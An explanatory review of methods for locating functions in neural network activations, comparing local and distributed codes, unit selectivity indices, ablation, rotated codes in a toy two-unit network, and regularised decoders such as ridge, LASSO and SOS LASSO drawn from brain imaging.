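# Identifying modular and distributed computation in neural network activations

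## What does it mean for a function to be local, distributed or modular?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements, called units or neurons. Each unit holds a single number, its activation, which changes with the input. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the current case, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers between them contain the hidden units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, input units send their activations to the hidden units, which compute their own activations and pass them on until the signal reaches the output. Each connection has a strength, called its connection weight, which multiplies the number sent along it. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are correct.

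Our example is a very small network that reports where a dot lies on a page. Its inputs are a, the dot's distance from the left edge, and b, its height. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and two outputs, which should equal a and b. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its connection weights and adds the results, and each output does the same with the hidden units. (Most real networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function, and their layers have hundreds or thousands of units.) The hidden activations form a vector, h = (h1, h2), which can be pictured as a point in a plane.

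Anyone with access to the program can read all these numbers, but it may still be unclear whether one hidden unit handles a and the other handles b, or whether both units handle both.

### Local and distributed codes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local code uses one unit for each thing, so you can tell from that unit alone whether the thing is present. A distributed code represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

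*Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* (Masquelier and Kheradpisheh, 2018) distinguishes local from distributed codes by how many different stimuli a given neuron responds to, rather than how many neurons respond to a given stimulus. If a network contained a hundred copies of a unit that responds only to dogs, all hundred would become active for every dog, but the code would still be local because any one of them would be enough to identify a dog. The two numbers can differ greatly. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, or some 2 million cells, while each cell responds to perhaps 50 to 150 objects. The second figure makes the code distributed.

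With n units that are either on or off, a local code can represent n things, while a distributed code can represent up to 2ⁿ. Hinton and colleagues also analysed coarse coding, in which each unit responds to any feature within a zone of radius r, and the zones overlap. Together, the active units specify a k-dimensional feature with an accuracy proportional to n·r^(k−1). For a six-dimensional feature, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone becomes less precise. The gain disappears when many features are close together, because each zone then contains several at once.

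The designers of an image classifier impose a local code on its last layer by giving each category its own output unit. They leave the code in the hidden layers to be determined by training. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh cite studies in which some hidden units responded to only one kind of object and others to several unrelated kinds.

Researchers have long disagreed about these definitions, and part of the disagreement matters in practice. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) stresses that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. Its example is a reading model with a layer of letter units and a layer of word units. The letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words, because every word activates several letter units and every letter unit serves many words. The paper adds that activity alone can be a poor guide to whether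 a code is local, since a unit dedicated to one word also responds partially to similar words. For example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue".

Defenders of local codes accept such partial responses. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, requires only that every familiar item have at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. In a well-known study of 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys, the number of faces that one could tell apart rose exponentially with the number of neurons recorded, which was taken to show that the code must be distributed. Page used his looser definition to dispute this. He simulated a network that was local by construction and reproduced the pattern, because a unit's weaker responses to other faces also carry information. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely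 Abstract Cognitive System*, comes closest to what an analyst of a trained network needs to know, because he asks whether a single unit's activity has a meaning of its own, without reference to the other units.

"Distributed" has several senses too. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder found in 1991 that some writers used the term to mean only that a representation extends over many units. He argued for a stronger requirement, superposition, in which the same units must represent different items. Anthropic has suggested that the term covers two ideas, composition and superposition, which affect how a network generalises in different ways.

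### Present, used, separable

A code describes how activations relate to things in the world. A claim about where a network carries out a function goes further, and can mean three things: that a layer contains the information the function needs, that the network uses that information, or that the function is separable from another, so that someone could damage either one without affecting the other. People often wrongly treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

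The presence of information is the easiest to establish. An analyst fits a decoder, or probe, a simple model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain that information. But a layer can also hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, calls "leftover" information, which no later step uses. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model answered wrongly, a linear decoder applied to its final layer recovered the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time in one test condition, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

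Within a single network, information can be decodable from activations that don't affect the output, and activations can affect the output even when the information can't be decoded from them. Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images, which it did without error (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*). This type of network divides an image into patches and computes a separate vector of activations for each, plus one summary vector that determines its answer. Huang and Chang fitted decoders for the count at every layer. They also copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed.

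In the middle layers, the decoders recovered the count poorly from patches that contained a shape, but copying such a patch from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the decoders exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on the same kind of patch, but copying it did not change the answer. The count could be decoded from the summary vector from the middle layers on, although the vector affected the answer only in the last layers. This mismatch between what could be decoded and what affected the answer held across the 20 pairs of images tested. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers use the patches at some depths and not at others. The results come from one small model on artificial images.

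Showing that functions are separable requires another kind of evidence. If damage to one part of a network impairs function A but not function B, B may just withstand damage better. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods from neuroscience with those for artificial networks, therefore give more weight to a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs A and spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. A module is a part of a network that passes this kind of test. It serves one function, and damaging it leaves other functions intact.

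In 1994, the psychologist Martha Farah showed that networks generally regarded as distributed could produce a double dissociation after local damage, and concluded that such a result does not prove a function is local. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that she had assumed her networks were distributed throughout without looking inside them. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and removed the units one at a time. Removing a unit caused a more severe and specific deficit the more local its role was. Both sides could be partly right, because "local" may refer to single units or to something larger.

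### How a code can be distributed and still modular

Hinton and colleagues had already warned against treating distributed codes and localised functions as rivals. A system still needs separate modules for very different kinds of thing, they wrote, and the distributed patterns occur inside those modules. Their phrase for this was "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In that picture each module has its own group of units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make a stronger claim: two functions can involve every unit in a layer and remain fully separable, provided that they occupy different directions in the space of activations. (They distinguish nested levels of modularity, of which separate groups of units is the strictest.)

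The dot network is enough to show how. Suppose that one trained version stores the position as h = (a, b), so that h1 copies a, h2 copies b, and each output copies one hidden unit. Another version has learned other weights:

h1 = (a + b)/√2 and h2 = (a − b)/√2

Its outputs undo the mixing by computing (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals a, and (h1 − h2)/√2, which equals b. Geometrically, the second version has turned the axes by 45 degrees (and flipped one of them, which makes no difference here). Both versions locate every dot perfectly, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. But in the rotated version, neither unit alone determines a or b. For example, h1 is about 2.83 for dots at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0).

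Correlation, the simplest tool to try, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation over many cases, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the dots are spread evenly over a square page. In the unrotated network, h1 has a correlation of 1 with a and 0 with b. In the rotated network, its correlation with each is 0.71, which shows that it mixes the two. The correlation between the two hidden units is zero in both networks. Stretching the page so that a varies twice as widely as b raises the correlation between the rotated units to 0.6, although the weights are unchanged and neither unit connects to the other.

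Linear regression finds the weighted sum of some quantities that comes closest to another quantity, usually by minimising the squared errors. Regressing a on h1 and h2 gives coefficients of 1 and 0 in the unrotated network, and 0.71 and 0.71 in the rotated one. The fit is perfect in both networks, so the hidden activations contain all the information about a. The coefficients are weights for predicting a from the hidden activations. Here they happen to equal the weights of the connections to the output for a, but cutting those connections would not change them, even though the network could no longer output a. This is because the regression uses only the hidden activations and a itself.

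To learn how a network uses an activation, one has to intervene on it. Ablation means replacing an activation, here with zero (other replacements are possible), and observing how the output changes. With a dot at (3, 1), zeroing h1 in the unrotated network changes the output for a from 3 to 0 and leaves the output for b at 1. Zeroing h2 does the opposite, which is a double dissociation between single units. In the rotated network, zeroing h1 leaves outputs of (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, and zeroing h2 leaves (a + b)/2 on both. Either ablation changes both outputs, so an analyst who stopped there would conclude that the network has no modules.

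That conclusion would be wrong. When a grows and b stays fixed, the hidden vector of the rotated network moves along the direction u = (1/√2, 1/√2). The extent of h along u is h·u = (h1 + h2)/√2, which is a. Subtracting that part gives

h − (h·u)u = (b/√2, −b/√2)

and the outputs become 0 and b. Removing the perpendicular direction, (1/√2, −1/√2), erases b and preserves a. The table gives both outputs for the dot at (3, 1).

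| Intervention | Unrotated network: outputs for a, b | Rotated network: outputs for a, b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Set h1 to zero | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Set h2 to zero | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Remove direction (1/√2, 1/√2) | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Remove direction (1/√2, −1/√2) | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar example. A network decides whether two inputs are both true (1) or not (0). Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees to produce two hidden values, h1 and h2, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. If h1 stood for the first input, copying h1 from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should change the answer to "true". But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". When Geiger and colleagues rotated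 the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, each input had its own dimension and every such swap had the expected effect. They called the earlier negative result spurious because it depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Not every distributed code can be separated this way, as Saha and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer of two units has to carry three quantities, along directions 120 degrees apart. Removing the direction of one takes away a quarter of the signal for each of the others and leaves both on a single line, where they interfere. Where separable directions do exist, researchers still have to find them, which is harder in a wide layer. A single angle describes every rotation of a two-unit layer, but a rotation of a 768-unit layer, the width of the network that Huang and Chang studied, has 294,528 independent angles.

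## Do the responses of single units show where a function is carried out?

The most direct way to look for a function is to examine a layer one unit at a time. An analyst runs the network on many inputs, records each unit's activation, and looks for units that respond more to one class of inputs than to others, or that vary more during one task than during another. Neuroscientists have studied brains in this way for over a century. But a selective unit shows where a network carries out a function only if the network depends on that unit, and the unit's responses alone can't establish that it does.

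### Measuring selectivity

For networks that sort images into classes, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over all the images in each class and computed

selectivity = (M − R)/(M + R)

where M is the highest of the class averages and R is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

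A unit with an average activation of 8 for dogs and 2 each for cats, horses and cars would have a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. If a second unit averaged 8 for dogs, 6 for cats, 4 for horses and 2 for cars, its mean for the classes other than dogs would be 4, and its selectivity would be (8 − 4)/(8 + 4) = 0.33. The second unit scores lower even though it helps to tell all four classes apart, while the first only separates dogs from the rest. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does reflect a unit's information about several classes. The formula also breaks down when activations can be negative, because the denominator may then be close to zero. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by using absolute values in the denominator.

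An index built on averages ignores how much a unit's activation varies from one dog to the next. An analysis of variance takes this into account. For N activations in K classes, it computes

F = [between/(K − 1)] / [within/(N − K)]

Here "within" is the sum of the squared distances from each activation to its class average, and "between" is the sum, over the same activations, of the squared distances from each activation's class average to the overall average. A large F is unlikely if the classes have the same true average. However, an analyst who tests 150 units at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect seven or eight false alarms even if no unit has a preference. To limit false alarms, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/150, or 0.00033.

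Some networks perform several tasks, and for these the natural comparison is between tasks. The fractional task variance of unit i for tasks A and B is

FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B))/(TV(A) + TV(B))

where TV(A) is the variance of the unit's activation across the trials of task A. It runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to 1, for a unit that varies only in task A. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance is more than three times as large in one task as in the other. (How many units pass depends heavily on the type of unit.) The measure doesn't depend on what the unit encodes, so it works for very different tasks. But a unit that is strongly and constantly active throughout task A has no variance there, and so gets no credit for it.

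The dot network from the previous section shows a more serious limitation of fractional task variance. Suppose the dot moves only sideways in task A and only up and down in task B, over the same range. In the unrotated network, h1 has a fractional task variance of 1 and h2 has a fractional task variance of −1. In the rotated network, both units score 0, although the two functions are just as separable.

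### When do networks learn local codes?

A high score on any of these measures is not enough to make a unit a local code. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) used a stricter test, which counted a unit as a local code for a category only if a gap separated its activations for all members of that category from its activations for everything else. Units that switched off for one category also counted.

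At the time, many researchers assumed that such networks always learned distributed codes, and few had checked. Gale and colleagues built artificial data so they could test every possible input. The data had ten classes with 50 examples each, and each example was a string of 500 zeros and ones. Every class had its own block of 50 positions that were always ones, while about a third of the remaining positions were ones at random. Each network had one hidden layer and had to produce an arbitrary 50-digit pattern for each class. All the networks learned the task perfectly.

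Local codes usually made up between 0 and 10 per cent of hidden units. They became rarer when the researchers corrupted the blocks that members of a class shared, and vanished once about 40 per cent of the 1s in a block had been changed to 0s. Giving each class its own output unit also drastically reduced the number of local codes. This surprised the researchers, who had avoided that design because they thought it might create local codes artificially. They concluded that local codes are unlikely to occur in the layer just before an image classifier's output.

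Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen hidden units, increased the number of local codes at high rates. The average network had 18 local codes without dropout, 16 at a rate of 20 per cent, and 74 at 90 per cent. Gale and colleagues suggest that having several copies of a local code protects against noise, because each copy is either intact or missing. If they are right, a network can contain many local codes without depending on any single one.

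Whether a unit is selective also depends on the inputs tested. If every picture of a tank has a blue sky, a unit that responds to blue sky will look like a tank detector. Selectivity can also arise without training for a function. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) reports that between 14 and 82 per cent of cells in simulated random networks responded significantly differently to two categories of stimulus. The preferences were weak. On average, comparing a cell's activity on two random trials, one from each category, correctly identified which was which about 54 per cent of the time.

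### A worked case: context in a recurrent network

Peck, Lu and Rissman applied a unit-by-unit index and a pattern-based index to the same hidden units in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (2026). They trained recurrent networks, which carry hidden activations over from one input to the next, to predict the next object in a sequence of 1,600. The objects came in pairs, and most pairings depended on the context. For example, object X might come before Y in context A and before Z in context B. The context changed every 50 pairs with no signal in the input, so accurate prediction required the 150 hidden units to carry information about the context from recent objects. They trained 50 networks for each of eight ranges of initial connection weights.

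Their "sparse context selectivity index" is the proportion of units that do *not* differ significantly between contexts, according to an analysis of variance for each unit with a Bonferroni correction. This makes it easy to misread. If 15 of the 150 units differ significantly, the index is 135/150, or 0.9. If none do, it is 1, so a network in which no single unit detectably codes for context gets the highest possible score for sparse coding of context.

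A unit can pass the test and still be a poor detector of context. With 200 activations from each context, F exceeds the corrected threshold of 12.75 when the two averages differ by about 0.36 standard deviations. If the activations follow a bell curve, someone who guessed the context from such a unit alone would be right about 57 per cent of the time. The test can also miss information about context. Suppose a unit is more active for object X in context A than in context B, and less active for another object by the same amount. Its activation averaged over objects is the same in both contexts, although anyone who knows the current object could read the context from it.

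The "distributed context representation index" would pick up this unit. For each object that comes first in a pair, Peck and colleagues averaged the hidden activations into a pattern of 150 numbers, separately for each context and for two halves of the data. They then correlated the patterns across the halves and computed

index = (W − B)/(1 − W)

where W is the average correlation within a context and B is the average correlation between contexts. The denominator penalises networks with noisy patterns. With W = 0.9 and B = 0.6 the index is 3, while with W = 0.7 and B = 0.4 it is only 1, although the difference between the correlations is the same.

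This index doesn't show how many units carry the context. Suppose that 140 units have the same activation in both contexts, half of them at 0.3 and half at −0.3, and the other ten change from 0.9 to −0.9. Those ten units alone lower the correlation between the two patterns to 0.25. The same network would score 0.93 on the sparse index, so the two indices are not opposite ends of one scale. Peck and colleagues state that by "distributed" they mean a difference in the overall pattern, whatever the number of selective units, which is a weaker sense than the standard one.

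Networks with small initial weights had high sparse scores, and those with initial weights between −0.6 and 0.6 had the highest distributed scores. On the hardest trials, the wrong option was the right answer for the other context. Only the networks with the highest distributed scores scored above chance on these trials in both contexts. Across 300 networks, a higher distributed score was associated with better accuracy on these trials in both contexts (p = 0.027 and p = 0.006). A higher sparse score was associated with better accuracy only in context B, which was learned more recently.

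This is evidence that networks whose patterns differ more between contexts tend to perform better, but it's weaker evidence that the differences cause the better performance. The regressions pool networks from six ranges of initial weights, and the range could affect the patterns and the accuracy separately. They leave out the 100 networks with the smallest initial weights, which would have strongly influenced the results. Peck and colleagues report no ablations, so we don't know whether the units or patterns that distinguish the contexts are the ones the networks use.

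### Does selectivity predict importance?

Morcos and colleagues tested this directly in 2018. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, they treated all the outputs of one filter as a unit. They then compared the increase in error with the unit's selectivity, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order.

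In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, highly selective units were no more important than others. Mutual information did not predict a unit's importance any better than selectivity did.

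These results are evidence against using selectivity to find the units that matter most overall, but a unit may matter for one class and barely affect overall accuracy. If a unit serves only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, who found that ablating class-selective units did impair particular classes, though not always the preferred one, and that gains on other classes often hid the loss. Redundancy is another problem, since several units may be able to stand in for one another. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), removing many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, even though removing single units had suggested otherwise.

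Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error. They minimised

error − α × (mean selectivity)

instead, so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At 0.12, accuracy was about what it had been without the intervention, and it fell when selectivity went below 0.10. In a CIFAR-10 network they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 for a loss of about 2 per cent in accuracy. Encouraging selectivity did harm at every strength they tried, and at the highest reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25 per cent.

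A network could in principle meet such a penalty by rotating its code, as in the dot example, so that directions remained selective while units did not. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. Their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so rotation doesn't explain the result in general. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where class information may simply have moved from individual units to combinations of them.

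The experiment shows that image classifiers can work well with very little selectivity in single units. It doesn't show that a network that has developed selective units makes no use of them. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they studied only convolutional networks for image classification.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tried the same inference on large language models, with mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a "localizer" from brain imaging. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and ranked units by a t-value, which compares the difference between a unit's average activations on the two sets with the variation within each set. Ablating the top 0.125 per cent of units reduced performance on language tests in ten models, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1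 for random units. Similar contrasts picked out units with a special role in reasoning in only three models, and in social inference in only four.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the ablated units may have been outliers, with activations so unusual that setting them to zero would disrupt any ability.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard and easy sums. Ablating the top 1 per cent of units from each comparison did not reduce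 performance on tests of the same ability significantly more than ablating random units. Ablating the units chosen for mathematics even impaired theory of mind more than ablating those chosen for theory of mind.

Jamaa and colleagues also ablated the "bottom" 1 per cent of units, and this did the greatest damage on one mathematics test. These units have the lowest t-values, and a strongly negative t-value means that a unit responds more to the control condition than to the task. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units least involved in the task, but a unit that responds more to easy sums than to hard ones could well be useful for mathematics. Choosing units by rank is another weakness, because some units will always be in the top 1 per cent even if all the differences are noise, and differences measured on ten stories per condition can be very noisy.

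Other recent tests support selectivity as a guide to function. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. But performance did not fall most on the phenomena that engaged the same units most consistently. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used several sets of localizer stimuli on 20 models and found that units selected for theory of mind did contribute to pragmatic reasoning (understanding implied meaning). The broader stimuli may explain why this result differs from that of Jamaa and colleagues, who recommended extending the stimulus sets.

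The comparison used to select units matters too. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) gave each neuron an impact score on each input and switched off only 28 neurons, about 0.006 per cent of the total. Performance fell by 17.8 per cent when these were the neurons whose scores differed most between examples of the target task and random inputs, but barely changed when they were chosen for high average scores or at random. High activity is also a poor criterion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that a neuron can be very active for a language without affecting how well the model predicts it.

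The best argument for using selectivity is that it takes little compute to measure. A language model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units has 131,072 units at the blocks' outputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues could rank them all by running 480 short inputs through the model, whereas ablating them one at a time would require 131,072 evaluations and would still miss units that can replace one another. It therefore makes sense to shortlist units by selectivity and then test the shortlist by ablation, with an equal number of random units as a control. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* follows this order in networks trained on five tasks, using fractional task variance to describe how neurons divide between tasks and then silencing whole clusters to find out which tasks depend on them. The approach fails if the function lies in a combination of units that are individually unremarkable, as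 in the rotated dot network.

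## Can decoding find a function that is spread over many units?

Looking at units one at a time works badly when each carries only a little information. Suppose 100 units each respond slightly more to faces than to places, with averages that differ by 0.2 standard deviations. A guess based on one unit would be right about 54 per cent of the time. If the noise is independent across units, the sum of all 100 activations differs by 2 standard deviations, and a guess based on the sum would be right about 84 per cent of the time. A decoder finds combinations like this by fitting weights to all the units in a layer at once.

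### Fitting and testing a decoder

The analyst runs the network on a set of labelled inputs and stores the activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A linear decoder gives each input a score

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the activation of unit i and βᵢ is its predictive weight. Logistic regression, a common choice for two classes, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and looks for the weights that make the true labels as probable as possible.

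A layer often has more units than the analyst has inputs. With 500 units and 72 inputs, some set of weights will almost always label every input correctly, even if the activations are pure noise. To discourage this, analysts add a penalty for large weights. The psychologists Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, minimise

(1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × (penalty)

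where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In ridge regression, or L2 regularisation, the penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, Σβ². In LASSO, or L1 regularisation, it is the sum of their absolute values, Σ|β|, which drives many weights to exactly zero.

The analyst has to choose λ from the data, and nested cross-validation is a way to do this without using the inputs that test the final decoder. With 72 inputs in six parts, the analyst sets aside one part of 12 and uses the other 60 to choose λ. For each candidate value, the analyst fits a decoder to 48 of the 60, scores it on the remaining 12, and repeats this with other splits. The analyst then fits a decoder to all 60 inputs, using the value with the best average score, and tests it once on the 12 inputs set aside. Doing the same for each of the six parts and averaging the test scores gives the held-out accuracy.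 With ten candidate values and five inner splits, this would take 300 fits, plus six final ones. If the analyst instead chose λ using the test inputs, the reported accuracy would be the best of ten scores on those inputs, and part of it would be due to luck.

This procedure produces six decoders with different weights, so it doesn't give a single list of the units involved. Cox and Rogers therefore fitted one more decoder to all the data, at the best value of λ, and used it only to see which units received weights.

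### How the penalties treat redundant units

Suppose the unrotated dot network had a third hidden unit, h3, that exactly copied h1. Any weights on h1 and h3 that add up to 1 would then perfectly predict a. The ridge penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if all the weight is on h1, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the weight is split equally, so ridge splits the weight between the copies. The LASSO penalty is 1 in both cases. In real data, where near-copies differ a little, LASSO tends to keep whichever happens to fit best and give the others zero weight.

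Ridge gives some weight to almost every unit, while LASSO selects a short list that can leave out units with the same information. Carroll, Cecchi and colleagues (2008) applied the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, to brain scans in *Prediction and interpretation of distributed neural activity with sparse models*. According to Cox and Rogers, the elastic net often gives every measurement a small weight, as ridge does, with no principled way to decide which measurements matter.

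Rotation also affects the penalties differently. The weights that predict a are 1 and 0 in the unrotated dot network, and 0.71 and 0.71 in the rotated one. Ridge penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 in both networks, so it does not favour codes that line up with single units. LASSO penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 in the unrotated network and 1.41 in the rotated one, so it favours solutions that use few units. A short list of units from LASSO is therefore partly a result of the penalty.

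### A simulation in which the answer is known

It is hard to check whether a method has picked out the right units in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which units carry a given piece of information. Cox and Rogers built an artificial test case in which they knew which units carried the information. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output, on 72 patterns, half from category A and half from category B. They trained it ten times from different random initial weights and treated the resulting networks like ten participants in a brain-imaging study. Each unit stood for a voxel, one of the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain. To imitate the scanner, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every activation.

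Some input and output units had an independent code, in which each unit was weakly but reliably more active for one category. The hidden units that connected them learned a distributed code. Items from the same category always evoked similar patterns over these hidden units, but a single unit could be more active for category A in one network, for B in another and for neither in a third. Other units responded to the patterns without encoding the category, and 28 irrelevant units contributed only noise.

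The researchers also gave the hidden units imaginary positions, since several brain-imaging methods depend on position. They used two layouts with the same connections. In the localized layout, the informative hidden units were grouped together in the same place in all ten networks. In the dispersed layout, they were scattered over four distant regions, mixed with uninformative units, and shuffled within each region from one network to the next.

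Univariate contrast, the standard method in brain imaging, averages each unit with its neighbours and tests whether the result differs between A and B across the ten networks. It found the units with an independent code and correctly showed which category each preferred. It missed the distributed code in both layouts because the hidden units' preferences varied and averaging cancelled them out.

A searchlight fits a separate decoder around each position, using only the units within a fixed radius, and tests whether its average accuracy exceeds chance. At the best radius, seven units, it found about half of the independent code and almost all of the distributed code in the localized layout, but it missed the distributed code in the dispersed layout. Widening the searchlight to 14 units didn't help, and obscured the distributed code even where the informative units were close together. Searchlights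 also can't show which category a unit responds to most strongly, since they map only accuracy.

Ridge and LASSO ignore position and fit one decoder to all the units of a network. Ridge reached a held-out accuracy of 59.2 per cent, where chance is 50, but it gave every unit a weight. Cox and Rogers then looked for units whose weights were among the largest quarter in at least eight of the ten networks, their threshold for exceeding chance. Informative units met this criterion no more often than expected by chance. LASSO reached 57.2 per cent, which was not significantly different from ridge. It reliably gave weights to only three units across the networks: two hidden units with the distributed code and one input or output unit. All three were informative, but LASSO missed most of the informative units.

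Two decoders can be about equally accurate even if one uses every unit and the other uses only a few. Held-out accuracy shows how much information a decoder extracted, but almost nothing about how many units carry it.

### Adding structure to the penalty

The alternative that Cox and Rogers propose is the sparse-overlapping-sets LASSO, or SOS LASSO. It fits all ten networks together, with separate weights for each, and assigns units at neighbouring positions in any of the networks to a shared set. In the simulation each set covered 14 consecutive positions and shared seven with the next. The penalty is

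Σ over sets [(1 − γ) Σ|β| + γ √(Σβ²)]

where the inner sums run over the weights in one set. The term Σ|β| is the LASSO penalty, which pushes individual weights to zero. The term √(Σβ²) makes it cheaper to put weights in a set that already has some. Two weights of 1 in the same set contribute √2, or 1.41, to this term, while two weights of 1 in different sets contribute 1 + 1 = 2. The parameter γ, which nested cross-validation chooses along with λ, sets the balance. At γ = 0 only the LASSO penalty remains. At γ = 0.5, the pair costs 1.71 in one set and 2 in two.

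Weights can still differ in size and sign within a set, so neighbouring units may have opposite preferences. SOS LASSO reached 68.3 per cent, significantly better than LASSO. It found much of the independent code and almost all of the distributed code in both layouts. The signs of the weights correctly showed that the input and output units had consistent preferences across networks but the hidden units did not.

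The comparison favoured SOS LASSO in two ways. It used data from ten networks at once, while ridge and LASSO used data from one at a time, and the informative hidden units lay in the same four regions in every network, even in the dispersed layout. The hidden units of an ordinary fully connected layer have no meaningful positions, and unit 17 in one trained network need not correspond to unit 17 in another. To use SOS LASSO on such layers, an analyst would need another reason to group units, such as the layer they belong to.

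Cox and Rogers also applied the methods to brain scans of ten people who looked at pictures of celebrities, famous places and objects. LASSO and SOS LASSO distinguished faces from other pictures about equally well (88.6 and 86.8 per cent), but LASSO chose voxels towards the back of the brain, near areas long associated with faces, while SOS LASSO chose voxels in all four lobes. SOS LASSO still reached 87 per cent using only voxels outside the standard face and place areas, so those voxels carried information too. When the task was to recognise places, it chose voxels only in the usual areas, which suggests that the method doesn't spread its choices across the brain regardless of the data.

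### Deleting the chosen units and refitting

A simpler remedy for LASSO's short lists is to fit a sparse decoder, delete the units it chose, fit another decoder to the remaining units, and repeat until accuracy reaches chance. *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* describes a version that runs ten rounds inside each fold of cross-validation, records the test accuracy of every round, and selects the number of rounds that gave the highest accuracy.

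If accuracy drops to chance after one round, the first list contained all the information that a linear decoder could use. *Holographic brain* reports preliminary results from brain scans in which accuracy for pain declined only gradually, with no clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant voxels. The researchers did not see this pattern for finger tapping, a simpler task.

Iterated LASSO pools the voxels from all the rounds, which gives a longer list than LASSO alone. Li, Colón and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, used it to classify pictures of faces, places and objects from scans of eight people. They reported 98 per cent accuracy on held-out images, with signal in about 8 per cent of voxels. In a later evaluation with nested cross-validation, *Are Faces, Places, and Objects Encoded in the Same Locations* found lower accuracy,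 with 83.5 per cent for iterated LASSO and 86.4 per cent for ordinary LASSO in a dataset of eight people. The corresponding figures in a second dataset of 35 scans were 60.7 and 60.9 per cent. Neither difference between the methods was significant. The extra voxels chosen by iterated LASSO did not improve the predictions, as one would expect if they mostly repeated information already in the first list.

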